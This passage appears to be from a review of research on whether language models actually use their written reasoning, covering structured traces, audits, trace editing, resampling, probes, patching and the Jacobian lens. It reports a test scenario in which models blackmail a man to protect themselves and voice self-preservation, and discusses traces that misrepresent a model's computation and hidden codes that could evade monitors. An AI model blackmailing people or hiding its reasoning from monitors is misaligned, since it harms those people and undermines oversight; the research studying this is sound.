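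Haiku 4.5 was one of the models that lost nothing in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Fan used only the hardest level of a similar collection of problems, which may explain part of the difference. Fan's format was also demanding, with separate fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach and each step with its verification. Haiku scored 80.7% when Fan asked for the same content in prose, so most of the loss came from the format rather than the extra content.

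Both studies remedied the loss by letting the model reason in prose first and converting the result afterwards. In Fan's tests, this recovered 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. The method suits a company that needs answers in JSON, but it is less useful for inspecting the reasoning, because the model has already worked out an answer before it writes the first named step. The named steps then summarise the prose, so a reader who checks them still needs to check the prose.

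### Auditing a medical score

Leng and colleagues call their checks on a trace audits. An audit first converts the trace into a table with one row per step, then runs a query on the table. Take the SIRS score, which doctors use to look for signs of inflammation throughout the body. It gives one point each for an abnormal temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white cell count. For an invented patient, a model might write this trace, shown here with simplified steps:

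| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| analyze_input | patient's notes and scoring rules | four rules: temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, white cells |
| get_data | temperature | 38.6 °C |
| eval_rule | above 38 or below 36? | 1 |
| get_data | heart rate | 104 |
| eval_rule | above 90? | 1 |
| get_data | white cells | 13,000 |
| eval_rule | above 12,000 or below 4,000? | 1 |
| sum_rules | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

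One audit counts the eval_rule steps and compares the result with the number of rules that analyze_input returned. It fails this trace because the model skipped the breathing rate and evaluated only three of the four rules. Another audit adds up the points and passes the trace, because 1 + 1 + 1 matches the model's answer of 3. That answer is correct if the patient was taking 18 breaths a minute, since the skipped rule would add no points, but at 24 breaths a minute the correct answer would be 4. The first audit fails the trace in both cases because it checks only the procedure.

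On the rule-based medical scores, 14.0% of the structured model's traces failed this audit. Answers were right in 21% of those cases, compared with 47% when the trace passed. The most common failure was a wrong sum, which occurred in 20.3% of traces. Answers were right in 26% of those cases, compared with 48% when the sum was correct. These differences don't prove that the skipped rules and wrong sums caused the wrong answers, because confusing notes could lead to errors in both the trace and the answer.

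The audit for skipped rules also misses most wrong answers. From the figures above, about 11% of all traces both failed the audit and had a wrong answer. Nearly 57% of all answers were wrong, so the audit caught about one in five of them. This can happen when a model writes the correct steps in the correct order but gets individual steps wrong, as a standard instruction-following version of the same Qwen model did. When Leng and colleagues prompted it to write named steps, only 1.6% of its traces had the wrong number of rule evaluations, but just 31% of its answers were right. They compare their audits to software tests, which catch only the faults they were written to find.

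### When the written arithmetic is wrong

For the medical formulas, one audit used Python to recalculate the arithmetic in each trace, and the results didn't match in 49.0% of the traces. Yet the answers were right 84% of the time when the arithmetic failed this check and 83% when it passed. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 was prompted to write the same kind of trace, 47.3% failed, also with no loss of accuracy.

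Rounding could explain many of these failures. Leng and colleagues mention in a footnote that the grading accepts any answer within a tolerance, while the audit requires exact equality. If a model writes 70 / 1.75² = 22.86, the step fails the audit because the exact value is 22.857142…, but the grader accepts it. An audit with the same tolerance as the grader would show how many real errors remain.

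The model may instead have calculated the result in its activations without using the written working. The audit can't distinguish this from rounding because it doesn't change the trace. To do so, an experimenter would have to change a written value by more than the tolerance.

### Typical and unusual traces

Someone has to write each of these audits by hand for a particular task. Leng and colleagues also tried a method that learns what traces for a task usually look like. It discards the values and keeps only the sequence of step names, such as "analyze_input, get_data, eval_rule, get_data, eval_rule, sum_rules". A simple statistical model then estimates how probable the sequence is. One version multiplies the probabilities of each name given the name before it, and others use hidden states or longer runs of names. None of these models requires information about which answers were correct.

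Leng and colleagues sorted the traces by probability and compared accuracy in the least typical third with accuracy in the most typical third. When one of the hidden-state models ranked the traces, accuracy on the medical formulas was 72% in the least typical third and 97% in the most typical. When a model that only counted how often each name occurred ranked the traces for the rule-based scores, accuracy rose from 32% in the least typical third to 57% in the most typical. Over all traces, the correlation between typicality and correctness was modest, between 0.08 and 0.26.

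An unusual sequence may reflect a difficult question rather than faulty reasoning. The method can also miss obvious faults. The trace with the skipped breathing rate would not stand out, because it has the same step names as a correct trace for a score with three rules. And if a model is usually wrong, its typical traces will be wrong too. On the rule-based scores, Claude Sonnet 3.5's more typical traces were less accurate, although the difference was not significant.

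Leng and colleagues then used typicality to decide which questions deserved extra attempts. With a budget of five attempts per question, this used 55% of the usual number of samples and got 46.8% of questions right, compared with 45.3% when every question got five attempts. A single attempt per question scored 44.2%, and they found no significant improvement over that.

### Translating prose into steps

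A model can also reason in ordinary prose while a second model turns the prose into named steps. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, use this approach, which requires no training. One language model first reads the problem, without the reasoning, and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. If it had the reasoning as well, it might leave out a constraint that the reasoning had broken. Another model then translates the reasoning into four types of step:

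- COMPUTE gives a variable a new value, using an expression that a computer can run.
- ASSUME brings in a premise from the problem.
- DEDUCE draws a conclusion by a named rule, such as "if A implies B, and A is true, then B is true". A catch-all rule covers inferences that fit no other.
- CONCLUDE states the final answer.

Each step also lists the facts and earlier steps it depends on. A program checks that these references never point forwards, runs the expressions, and tests any constraint that has a mathematical form, such as that a robot's position is not [2, 3]. In the multiplication example, a COMPUTE step might read total = 7 * 2 + carry. If the carry is 1 and the trace gives the total as 17, the program reports an error. Another language model does the remaining checks, such as whether a claim follows from its premises by the stated rule. If any check fails, the first model gets a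 report identifying the faulty step and tries again, up to five times.

The share of checks that ordinary code could do varied widely. On AIME problems, code handled 80.7% of the checks on calculations but only 10.8% of those on constraints. On CLUTRR, a test about family relationships in short stories, it handled 2.8% and 0.8% respectively, so language models did nearly all the checking.

With a version of the Qwen3-Next model trained for long reasoning, VeryTrace raised accuracy on AIME from 83.3% to 90.0%, or from 25 to 27 correct answers on only 30 problems. On planning a robot's route, success rose from 60.3% to 89.3%. On family relationships, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 70.0%, but a method in which the model asks itself checking questions, without any formal steps, reached 70.3%. Some of these gains may come from VeryTrace's repeated attempts, since plain prompting allowed only one.

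Zhong and colleagues tested whether the program's checks mattered by replacing them with a language model's judgement. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on AIME and from 82% to 77% on the largest robot maps, but rose by one percentage point on the smallest. When VeryTrace checked other models' solutions to school mathematics problems, it accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones.

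*Typed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) proposes a stricter way to check deductions, based on a correspondence between logic and programming. Each statement becomes a type, and a proof of the statement becomes a program of that type. An inference from P to Q is a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. If a model uses the inference without proving P, the function has no valid input and the type checker rejects the step. This replaces a language model's judgement with an exact test, provided someone can express P and Q formally.

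In VeryTrace, a translator writes the named steps after the model solving the problem has finished its first answer. That model then gets error reports about the steps. A valid trace therefore shows that the translator's version of the argument is internally consistent. It reflects the computation behind the answer only if the translation matches the prose and the prose matches the computation.

### Valid steps and useful steps

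Audits and verifiers can establish that a trace is valid, but only an intervention, such as an edit, can show whether the model used it. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) showed with small models and artificial word problems that correct answers and valid steps don't always go together.

In these problems, every quantity depends on others in a known way. One problem is to find the number of organs in a salt marsh, given the number of manatees in the marsh and the organs in each manatee. In the trace, the model gives each quantity a one-letter name, such as w for a manatee's ilea, and calculates it from earlier ones. A program checks the names, the arithmetic, the final quantity and whether each step used the right inputs. Here, A (manatees in the marsh) and Q (a manatee's salivary glands) both equal 21. If the model writes A + w instead of Q + w,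 the sum is correct, but the trace is invalid because the step used the wrong input.

Puduppully and colleagues trained their models only on valid traces, for problems with up to 15 operations. At 15 operations, 0.5% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. At 23 operations, 31.6% did, and slightly more than half of those invalid traces had no syntax or arithmetic errors. Checking only the trace, without the structure of the problem, would not have caught them. Nobody had given the models an incentive to hide anything, and the problems were just longer than those in training.

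Invalid traces can also be useful. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces with the words and numbers shuffled in roughly the first 30% of sentences. It never wrote a valid trace, but it solved 75% of the problems with 15 operations, compared with 25% for a model that wrote no trace. When they trained a model on traces from unrelated problems, it solved 82% of problems within the range of its training, but the model without a trace solved 88%, so the unrelated traces did not help. Puduppully and colleagues note that they did not measure faithfulness, and that results from such small models can't establish how larger ones behave.

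Rewarding correct answers doesn't reliably make traces more valid either. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes models that learned to solve mazes by imitating the traces of a search algorithm. Rewarding them for correct solutions in further training made them more accurate without necessarily making their traces more valid, even when they had first learned from traces of the wrong mazes. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that the share of correct solutions with a valid trace fell as the problems became harder. A format reward like the one Leng and colleagues added would not correct this, because a badly reasoned trace can be perfectly formatted.

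A developer can reward a model for writing valid steps. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), the model writes structured steps along with its prose and earns a high reward if every step passes a formal check. *LogicTrack* (2026) checks steps with a logic solver while the model is still writing, and makes the model go back and rewrite those that fail. Across seven models and eight tests, this made many more steps verifiable and generally preserved or improved accuracy. Still, a model could pass either check with valid steps that played no part in how it found the answer.

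Other systems avoid this gap by letting software act on the symbols. In *SCOPE* (2026), a theorem-proving system, the language model chooses about six operators per problem from a fixed set instead of writing prose. A separate engine carries out each operator, so changing one changes what the engine does and affects the result. The system records every choice, and its developers traced all 101 errors to the last operator in the chain.

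In *Forethought*, Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) combine ordinary code with neural network steps. Each step has a contract that specifies the kind of output it must produce, and the system enforces the contract as it runs. The code steps are correct by construction, while the learned steps have only passed tests. On tasks that use software tools, accuracy was a median of 32% higher than when the same model worked from a plain prompt, and most of the gain disappeared without the contracts. In both systems, a reader can rely on the record of what the software did, but the reasons the model chose a particular operator or output are still in its activations.

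## What happens when a written value is changed?

To test whether a model uses a written step, an experimenter keeps the question fixed, replaces one value, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the trace follows a known algorithm, a short program can calculate the answer the new value should produce. Comparing the model's answer with that prediction is a stricter test than checking whether the answer changed, because an edit that merely disrupts the model's reasoning can also change the answer.

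### Changing a carry from 2 to 4

Zhu and colleagues made edits of this kind to the traces of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the small model they had trained to write out long multiplication. One trace included 8493 × 7, worked from right to left, and they changed the first carry from 2 to 4:

| Step | Original | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 7 = 21 | digit 1, carry 2 | digit 1, carry 4 |
| 9 × 7 = 63, plus the carry | 65: digit 5, carry 6 | 67: digit 7, carry 6 |
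| 4 × 7 = 28, plus the carry | 34: digit 4, carry 3 | 34: digit 4, carry 3 |
| 8 × 7 = 56, plus the carry | 59: digit 9, carry 5 | 59: digit 9, carry 5 |
| Product | 59,451 | 59,471 |

The model wrote 59,471, as predicted. The edited line still contained "3*7=21", so the model could have recovered the original carry, but it used the 4.

Zhu and colleagues repeated this on about 10,000 multiplications of two four-digit numbers, changing one randomly chosen number in each trace. In 7,383 of 9,999 cases (74%), the final answer matched the prediction. Some of these edits were easy to follow. When the edited number was the final result, for instance, the model only had to copy it. They sorted the 2,616 failures into five types:

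- Shortcut errors (1,291): the model skipped the written working on an easy line, usually one that multiplied by 0 or 1.
- Addition errors (767): it added up the lines incorrectly.
- Reconstruction errors (496): the product it wrote for a line conflicted with the digits it had just worked out.
- Copying errors (6): it did not copy a line's product correctly into the final sum.
- Other errors (56).

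The model was almost always right on unedited problems, so the edits probably caused many of the addition errors as well. In one shortcut error, on the line 7967 × 1000, changing a carry from 0 to 9 altered the next digit as it should. But the model then left the line's product unchanged, apparently because it copied 7967 instead of collecting the digits.

Zhu and colleagues also trained the model on a grid puzzle. The aim is to find the path with the largest sum from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. For each cell, the model writes the best sum of any path that reaches it. Edits succeeded more often here than in multiplication, but this test can be easier to pass because a model that ignores an edit may still give the predicted answer. In one of their example grids, the model writes 20 for the second cell and finishes with 498. Changing the 20 to 29 should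 still give 498, because the best path doesn't go through that cell.

Models trained on multiplication traces with the words removed, leaving only numbers and symbols, multiplied about as well as those trained on the full traces, and sometimes better. A number's position was evidently enough to mark it as a carry. Because this test involved retraining, it doesn't show that a model trained with the word "carry" makes no use of it.

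Evidence from activations supports the same conclusion for simple arithmetic. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) found that models worked out intermediate values while writing the trace, not before they started it.

### Truncated traces and planted mistakes

Earlier experiments rarely had such an exact prediction. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave eight multiple-choice tests to a model with 175 billion parameters. They cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence out of five, the other four probably didn't determine it.

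The full trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a collection of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three collections of school science questions. The model could answer most of the science questions without a trace, whereas on AQuA a trace raised its accuracy from 28% to 43%. A trace can also affect answers without making them more accurate. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, accuracy rose only from 42% to 43%, but cutting the trace short changed the answer more often than on any other test except AQuA.

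Lanham and colleagues also had a language model plant a mistake in one sentence of the reasoning, and the original model then continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. When the 24% was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. The options did not include 6%, so it chose 4.67%. The edit affected the answer, but nobody could have predicted 4.67% from it. Planting mistakes and truncating the reasoning ranked the eight tests in nearly the same order.

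The format of the reasoning also affects the result. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a companion paper from 2023, found that planted mistakes changed answers most often when the model split a question into subquestions and answered each one separately. A model that sees only part of the problem has fewer ways to recover from a mistake.

The position of a mistake can matter more than its content. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) separated errors in the reasoning from errors in a final line that states the answer. A three-billion-parameter model got 95% right when the reasoning was corrupted but the final line was correct, and 40% when the reasoning was correct but the final line was wrong. An eight-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. Models were most sensitive to corruption near the end of traces that had a final answer line, and near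 the beginning of traces that didn't. A study that finds the late steps most important may therefore have measured how readily a model copies an answer.

### When the answer stays the same

Suppose that after the edit to 8493 × 7, the model had still written 59,451. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The model does not use the written carry. It multiplies the numbers again and writes the carry only because its training traces had one.
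- The model reads the 4, detects a conflict with the 21 on the same line and goes back to 2, with or without saying so.
- The model gets the carry from somewhere else, such as the 21 itself or an activation computed at that position.

Only the first explanation makes the carry decorative. Under the second, the model reads it, and under the third, the model needs the same information but has another copy. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) raises the same problem for tests that remove steps. A model with several routes to an answer can appear not to reason at all, and a model that detects the intervention can compensate for it.

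Large reasoning models often visibly correct mistakes in their written reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine such models partway through correct solutions and inserted wrong steps, invented facts or irrelevant text. The models nearly always recovered, often after writing "Wait". Inserting a wrong step made the traces of eight models 9% to 32% longer on average, and those of the ninth far longer.

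Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning lowered accuracy more consistently than inserting errors did. It also cut the share of sentences expressing doubt from 15.3% in ordinary traces to 7.6% in continuations of reworded ones. This makes it harder to use paraphrasing to detect a private code. If accuracy falls, the paraphrase may have destroyed a hidden message, but it may also have made the model less inclined to check its work.

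Models sometimes recover from a wrong value without showing the correction. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a false sum such as 3 + 4 = 6 led a DeepSeek-R1 model to conclude its reasoning with $20, but it gave the correct final answer of $18. On school mathematics problems, the R1 models did this in 55% to 78% of cases and corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. Phan and colleagues attribute this to a hidden ability to detect errors.

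Alternatively, the models may have ignored the written reasoning and solved the problem again when writing the final answer. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question and, separately, by requiring the answer to begin "Based on my thinking above". The models still recovered. These results make the alternative less likely but don't rule it out, since the written reasoning may repeat the numbers from the question, and a model can write the required words and still redo the calculation.

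The same models rarely corrected their own mistakes. When the eight-billion-parameter R1 model reached a wrong conclusion on its own, its final answer was right only about 11% of the time. A planted error in an otherwise easy problem may be easier to catch than an error the model makes because the problem is hard. Edits can therefore make a model look better at correcting itself than it is.

Noticing an error is also different from noticing an edit. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that reasoning models were only modestly able to tell that someone had changed a trace, and were about as good with other models' traces as with their own. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), some models carried on with a wrong calculation, while others called it a typo and recalculated. One wrote that it would review the solution for mistakes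 but never identified the error.

Because of such cases, researchers have to decide what counts as a response to an edit. *RFEval* (2026) counts an edit as influential if it changes either the later reasoning or the answer. To call a model faithful, it also requires the reasoning and the answer to agree both before and after the edit, so the R1 model that reasoned to $20 but answered $18 would fail.

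### Easy problems and hard ones

How often a model follows an edit depends strongly on the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) collected 21,238 continuations of edited traces from Google's Gemma-2-9B, using only problems the model had answered correctly before the edit. They changed numbers or operators in the traces for mathematics problems and inserted statements in the others, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was right. The table shows percentages.

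| Test | Accuracy before editing | Ignored the edit | Corrected it openly | Reached a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

The last column is the most reliable because it depends mainly on whether the answer was right. A language model classified whether the 15,336 continuations that did not end in an error had ignored the edit or corrected it. The share classified as ignoring it ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the model's prompt. Two people who read 500 continuations agreed on 97.4% of them, and judged that many of the supposed corrections had ignored the edit. But even a careful reader can't distinguish a model that ignored a wrong number from one that silently corrected it.

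Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the explained variation to the difficulty of the task. Changing numbers led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but 64.5% on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. False statements in words caused errors at most 24.2% of the time on that arithmetic, so the type of edit seems to have mattered there too.

The paper concludes that on easy tasks the trace gives no information to someone monitoring the model. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it tested only whether the model needed the step, and a step can be accurate even if the model doesn't need it.

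### Rubrics, checklists and code

Zhu and colleagues trained their model to follow one algorithm, whereas Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, edited structured records that 12 general-purpose models were prompted to write. One task was to grade a chemistry answer by marking each rubric item true or false and adding the points for the true ones. The others were to check a claim using a list of yes-or-no questions, to check a statement against a table by writing a query, and to trace the variables in a short Python function. In every task the record determines the answer, so flipping one rubric item, for example, implies a particular new score.

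Before any edit, the models' verdicts in the claim-checking task matched their own checklists 72% of the time on average. The verdicts matched both the original checklist and the edited one only 49% of the time. Averaged over the models, the gap between these two rates was about 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks. It was smaller on the table task, where the models' answers often conflicted with their own queries even before an edit.

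Larger models generally followed the rubric better, probably because the score is hard to guess without adding up the points. Tracing code gave the opposite result. The largest Qwen3 model's answers matched its own trace 74% of the time, but matched both the original and the altered trace only 16% of the time. The function and its input were still in the prompt, so a capable model could compute the answer from them and ignore the altered variable.

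Models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error. This is a problem for a doctor or teacher who wants to correct a checklist and have the model update its decision. The comparison is not quite even, however, because the corrections all came from questions on which the model had got the record wrong, and those questions may have been harder.

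Telling the models to give the record priority had mixed effects. Training an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs of answers, one that followed the edit and one that ignored it, raised the share of answers matching both rubrics from 52% to 73%, but brought no improvement on the claim-checking task. Having the model pass the record to a software tool that calculated the answer worked best. The model then only had to copy the record accurately, and the gap fell to under three points in most cases.

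### Letting the model write the alternative

A handwritten edit may fail because the model would never have written that text. Resampling avoids this by returning to a point in the trace and letting the model write a different continuation.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied this to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10 difficult mathematics problems. For each sentence Sᵢ, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 from just before it. From the second group they selected those in which the new sentence, Tᵢ, had a different meaning. They then compared the final answers:

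importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A) is the distribution of answers with the original sentence, and p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) is the distribution with a sentence of different meaning in its place. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero if they are the same.

By this measure, the most important sentences were those that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, such as a decision to go back and check. Calculations mattered less. But when Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the trace after each sentence and demanded an answer, calculations had the largest effect. The two results are compatible because the plan makes the calculation likely, and the calculation supplies the answer. Once a model has decided to convert a number to binary, for example, it will probably do the conversion however it words the next sentence.

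A follow-up paper, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), compared resampling with ordinary edits in a test scenario where models blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair, apparently to protect themselves. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, and sentences taken from other traces, had little effect on how often the models blackmailed him. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

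Removing a sentence is harder than replacing it, because the model may make the same point later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace. Statements about self-preservation, such as the claim that the model's survival came first, disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them barely changed the decision, although a reader looking for the model's motive would probably have picked them out. Planning statements were harder to remove and had more influence.

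Resampling works less well for a value such as a carry. After "3*7=21, digit 1", a competent model writes "carry 2" almost every time, so resampling gives no other values to compare. To see what the model does with a carry of 4, someone has to replace the 2 with a 4.

### Several verdicts on one trace

An answer can depend on some steps in a trace and not on others. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cut traces at steps that the model appeared to have written after settling on its answer. This preserved or improved the answer more often than cutting the same traces at comparable steps elsewhere. A single faithfulness score for the whole trace would not show this difference.

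An edit can also come too late to have an effect. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents had to decide what to do with files depending on whether they were locked. The researchers changed a file's written status after the agent had finished its plan. The change showed up in the agent's activations, but it altered the decision to move the file in only one case. One edited trace listed alpha.log as unlocked but still contained the instruction not to touch it and the statement that report.txt was the only unlocked file. The agent left alpha.log alone. It may well have used the file's status when it made the plan, but this edit could not test that.

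The choice of problems affects the verdict as well. Many edit studies, including those by Jia and Mu and by von Recum and colleagues, use only problems that the model first answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show that such a restriction shifts the measured rate by

Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

where C is 1 if the original answer was correct and A is 1 if the model responds correctly to a changed value. If a model tends to succeed at both on the same easy problems, the covariance is positive and the restricted rate is too high. Of 1,000 arithmetic problems, the model GLM-5.3 responded correctly to the change in 50.7%, but in 58.1% of those it had originally solved. Pan and Pan changed the value in the problem and not in the trace, so these rates do not measure use of the trace. They do show how much the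 selection of problems can matter.

Replacing a written value and replacing the activations behind it can give different results, even on the same problems. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B chains of made-up facts to follow, such as "The r of X is Y", with each intermediate name written as a numbered step. Replacing a name in the text led to the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, compared with 76.9% when they left the text alone and replaced the activations behind the name. The gap was widest, at 20 percentage points, on the shortest chains, where the model was most often right.

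## How does editing text differ from probing and patching activations?

A text edit changes a token, and the model then recomputes every activation at that token and after it. An activation edit, like the one Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane made to the activations behind their written names, starts at one layer and one token position. It leaves the printed word unchanged, along with everything the model computed in lower layers or at earlier tokens. The researcher has to know which vector to change and what its numbers represent. Probes and similar tools help with this, but the model may not use the information they find to produce its answer.

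### Training a probe

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a network that researchers trained to play the board game Othello. They wanted to know whether its activations recorded the position on the board, such as whether square e4 held a black tile. A simple probe for this takes four steps:

1. Run the network on many games and save the activation vector h at one layer after each move.
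2. Label each vector 1 if e4 held a black tile at that moment and 0 if it didn't.
3. Adjust a list of weights w and a number b until σ(w·h + b) is close to the labels. Here w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into a probability.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on games left out of the third step.

Training a probe requires labelled examples, so someone has to know the right answer for each one. Chalmers points out that this is possible for a board game but much harder in realistic cases, and that each new fact needs its own probe.

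An accurate probe shows that an activation contains the information, but not that the later layers use it. Suppose an activation had two numbers, (3, 1), and the later layers doubled the first and ignored the second. A probe could read the second number perfectly, yet changing it from 1 to 0 would leave the output at 6. Training the probe would not reveal this, because it doesn't involve the later layers. In the Othello study, the researchers tested whether the network used such information by changing the pattern for a black tile on e4 into the pattern for a white one. The network then made moves better suited to a board with a white tile there.

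### Patching an activation

Activation patching tests use without requiring anyone to decode the activation first. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, explain it with two prompts and three forward passes:

1. Run the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris". Save its activations.
2. Run the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome".
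3. Run the target prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and token position with the saved one from the same place.

If the third pass produces "Paris", the saved activation was enough to cause that answer in the new context. If it still produces "Rome", the relevant information may be elsewhere in the network, so researchers usually repeat the test at many layers and positions.

The choice of source prompt determines what the patch tests. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum differ in city, country, age and much else, and the patch carries over all of these differences. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), a study of models that answer questions by combining up to four facts, used more closely matched pairs. Each pair differed in only one intermediate name, so an effect could be attributed to that name.

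Lincroft and colleagues also show the activations as words, using the logit lens. This method takes the matrix that turns the model's last vector into a score for every token and applies it to a vector from an earlier layer. In one of their examples, the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 activation at "Tower". Patching that activation into the Colosseum prompt made the model output "Paris", so the top word was an incomplete guide to the activation's effect.

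### The Jacobian lens

A probe finds only the fact it was built for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used the model's whole vocabulary instead. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, their Jacobian lens finds, for every word, the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word at some later point. The researchers take the names from the vocabulary and attach them after training, whereas a concept-bottleneck model routes its predictions through units that people have named in advance.

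The method starts from the effect of a small nudge. If a researcher slightly changes an activation at layer ℓ and position t, the final-layer vectors at that position and later ones change too. A Jacobian is a table of these rates of change, with an entry for each pair of numbers in the two vectors. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

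They then read an activation h with

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U is the model's own scoring matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The formula gives a ranked list of words that this activation tends to make the model output, now or later. The averaging is meant to separate a pattern's general effect from its effect in one context. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens.

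Gurnee and colleagues used this lens to find intermediate results that the models relied on but did not write out. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answered "8", and "spider" was readable in its middle layers. When they swapped the spider pattern for the ant pattern and left the rest of the activation unchanged, Claude answered "6". On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

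Opus 4.5 was also given the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. At the last token, the lens's top-ranked number went through the same three values a person would write, in the same order: 21 in one group of layers, 42 about 8% of the network's depth later, and the answer, 49, only near the final layers.

The spider pattern might already contain some of the pattern for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before computing the answer.

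The word-linked patterns made up at most 10% of the variation in the activations but had a disproportionate effect on the model's answers. For 90 questions, the researchers built a representation of the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a word-linked part and a remainder. Swapping the word-linked part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from altering the word-linked patterns in later layers, swapping it changed the answer as predicted in only 6% of trials.

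Even when a pattern linked to a word can be read, the model may not be using it for the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. Researchers then replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the one for "French". The model now answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when the task was to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the information needed for that task must have been available in some other form.

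Gurnee and colleagues compare these patterns to a global workspace, which in one theory of human consciousness is a small store of information shared by many separate brain processes. They take no position on whether models have experiences. In the experiment most relevant to written reasoning, they removed the ten strongest word-linked patterns at each position across a band of layers. This greatly reduced accuracy on questions that required an unstated intermediate step. Accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold internally.

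### Outside criticism of the lens

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, for a public review. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda accepts that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives useful access to it. But Nanda expects many false positives and missed concepts, and considers the lens better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

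Nanda and two collaborators also repeated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. Several results held up, but the experiments on rhyme and multi-step arithmetic did not replicate. Nanda says this could be due to the team's own mistakes or to the weaker model. On questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping the pattern for the answer always worked better than swapping the pattern for the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose patterns are closely related. If so, swapping the pattern for France partly swaps the one for Paris too, so a successful swap doesn't prove that the model reasoned in two steps.

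Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, examine what the averaging does. For a direction v in the activations, the lens responds with strength

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

where a is the average size of the direction's effect, ρ_τ measures how steady the effect is across later tokens, and ρ_c measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both ρ values lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a pattern pushes the output by +10 in half of all contexts and by −10 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the lens cannot show it, however much the model relies on it. Ostrow and colleagues remain neutral on whether the patterns that survive averaging form a workspace. They also prove that such patterns can account for any share of the variation, large or small.

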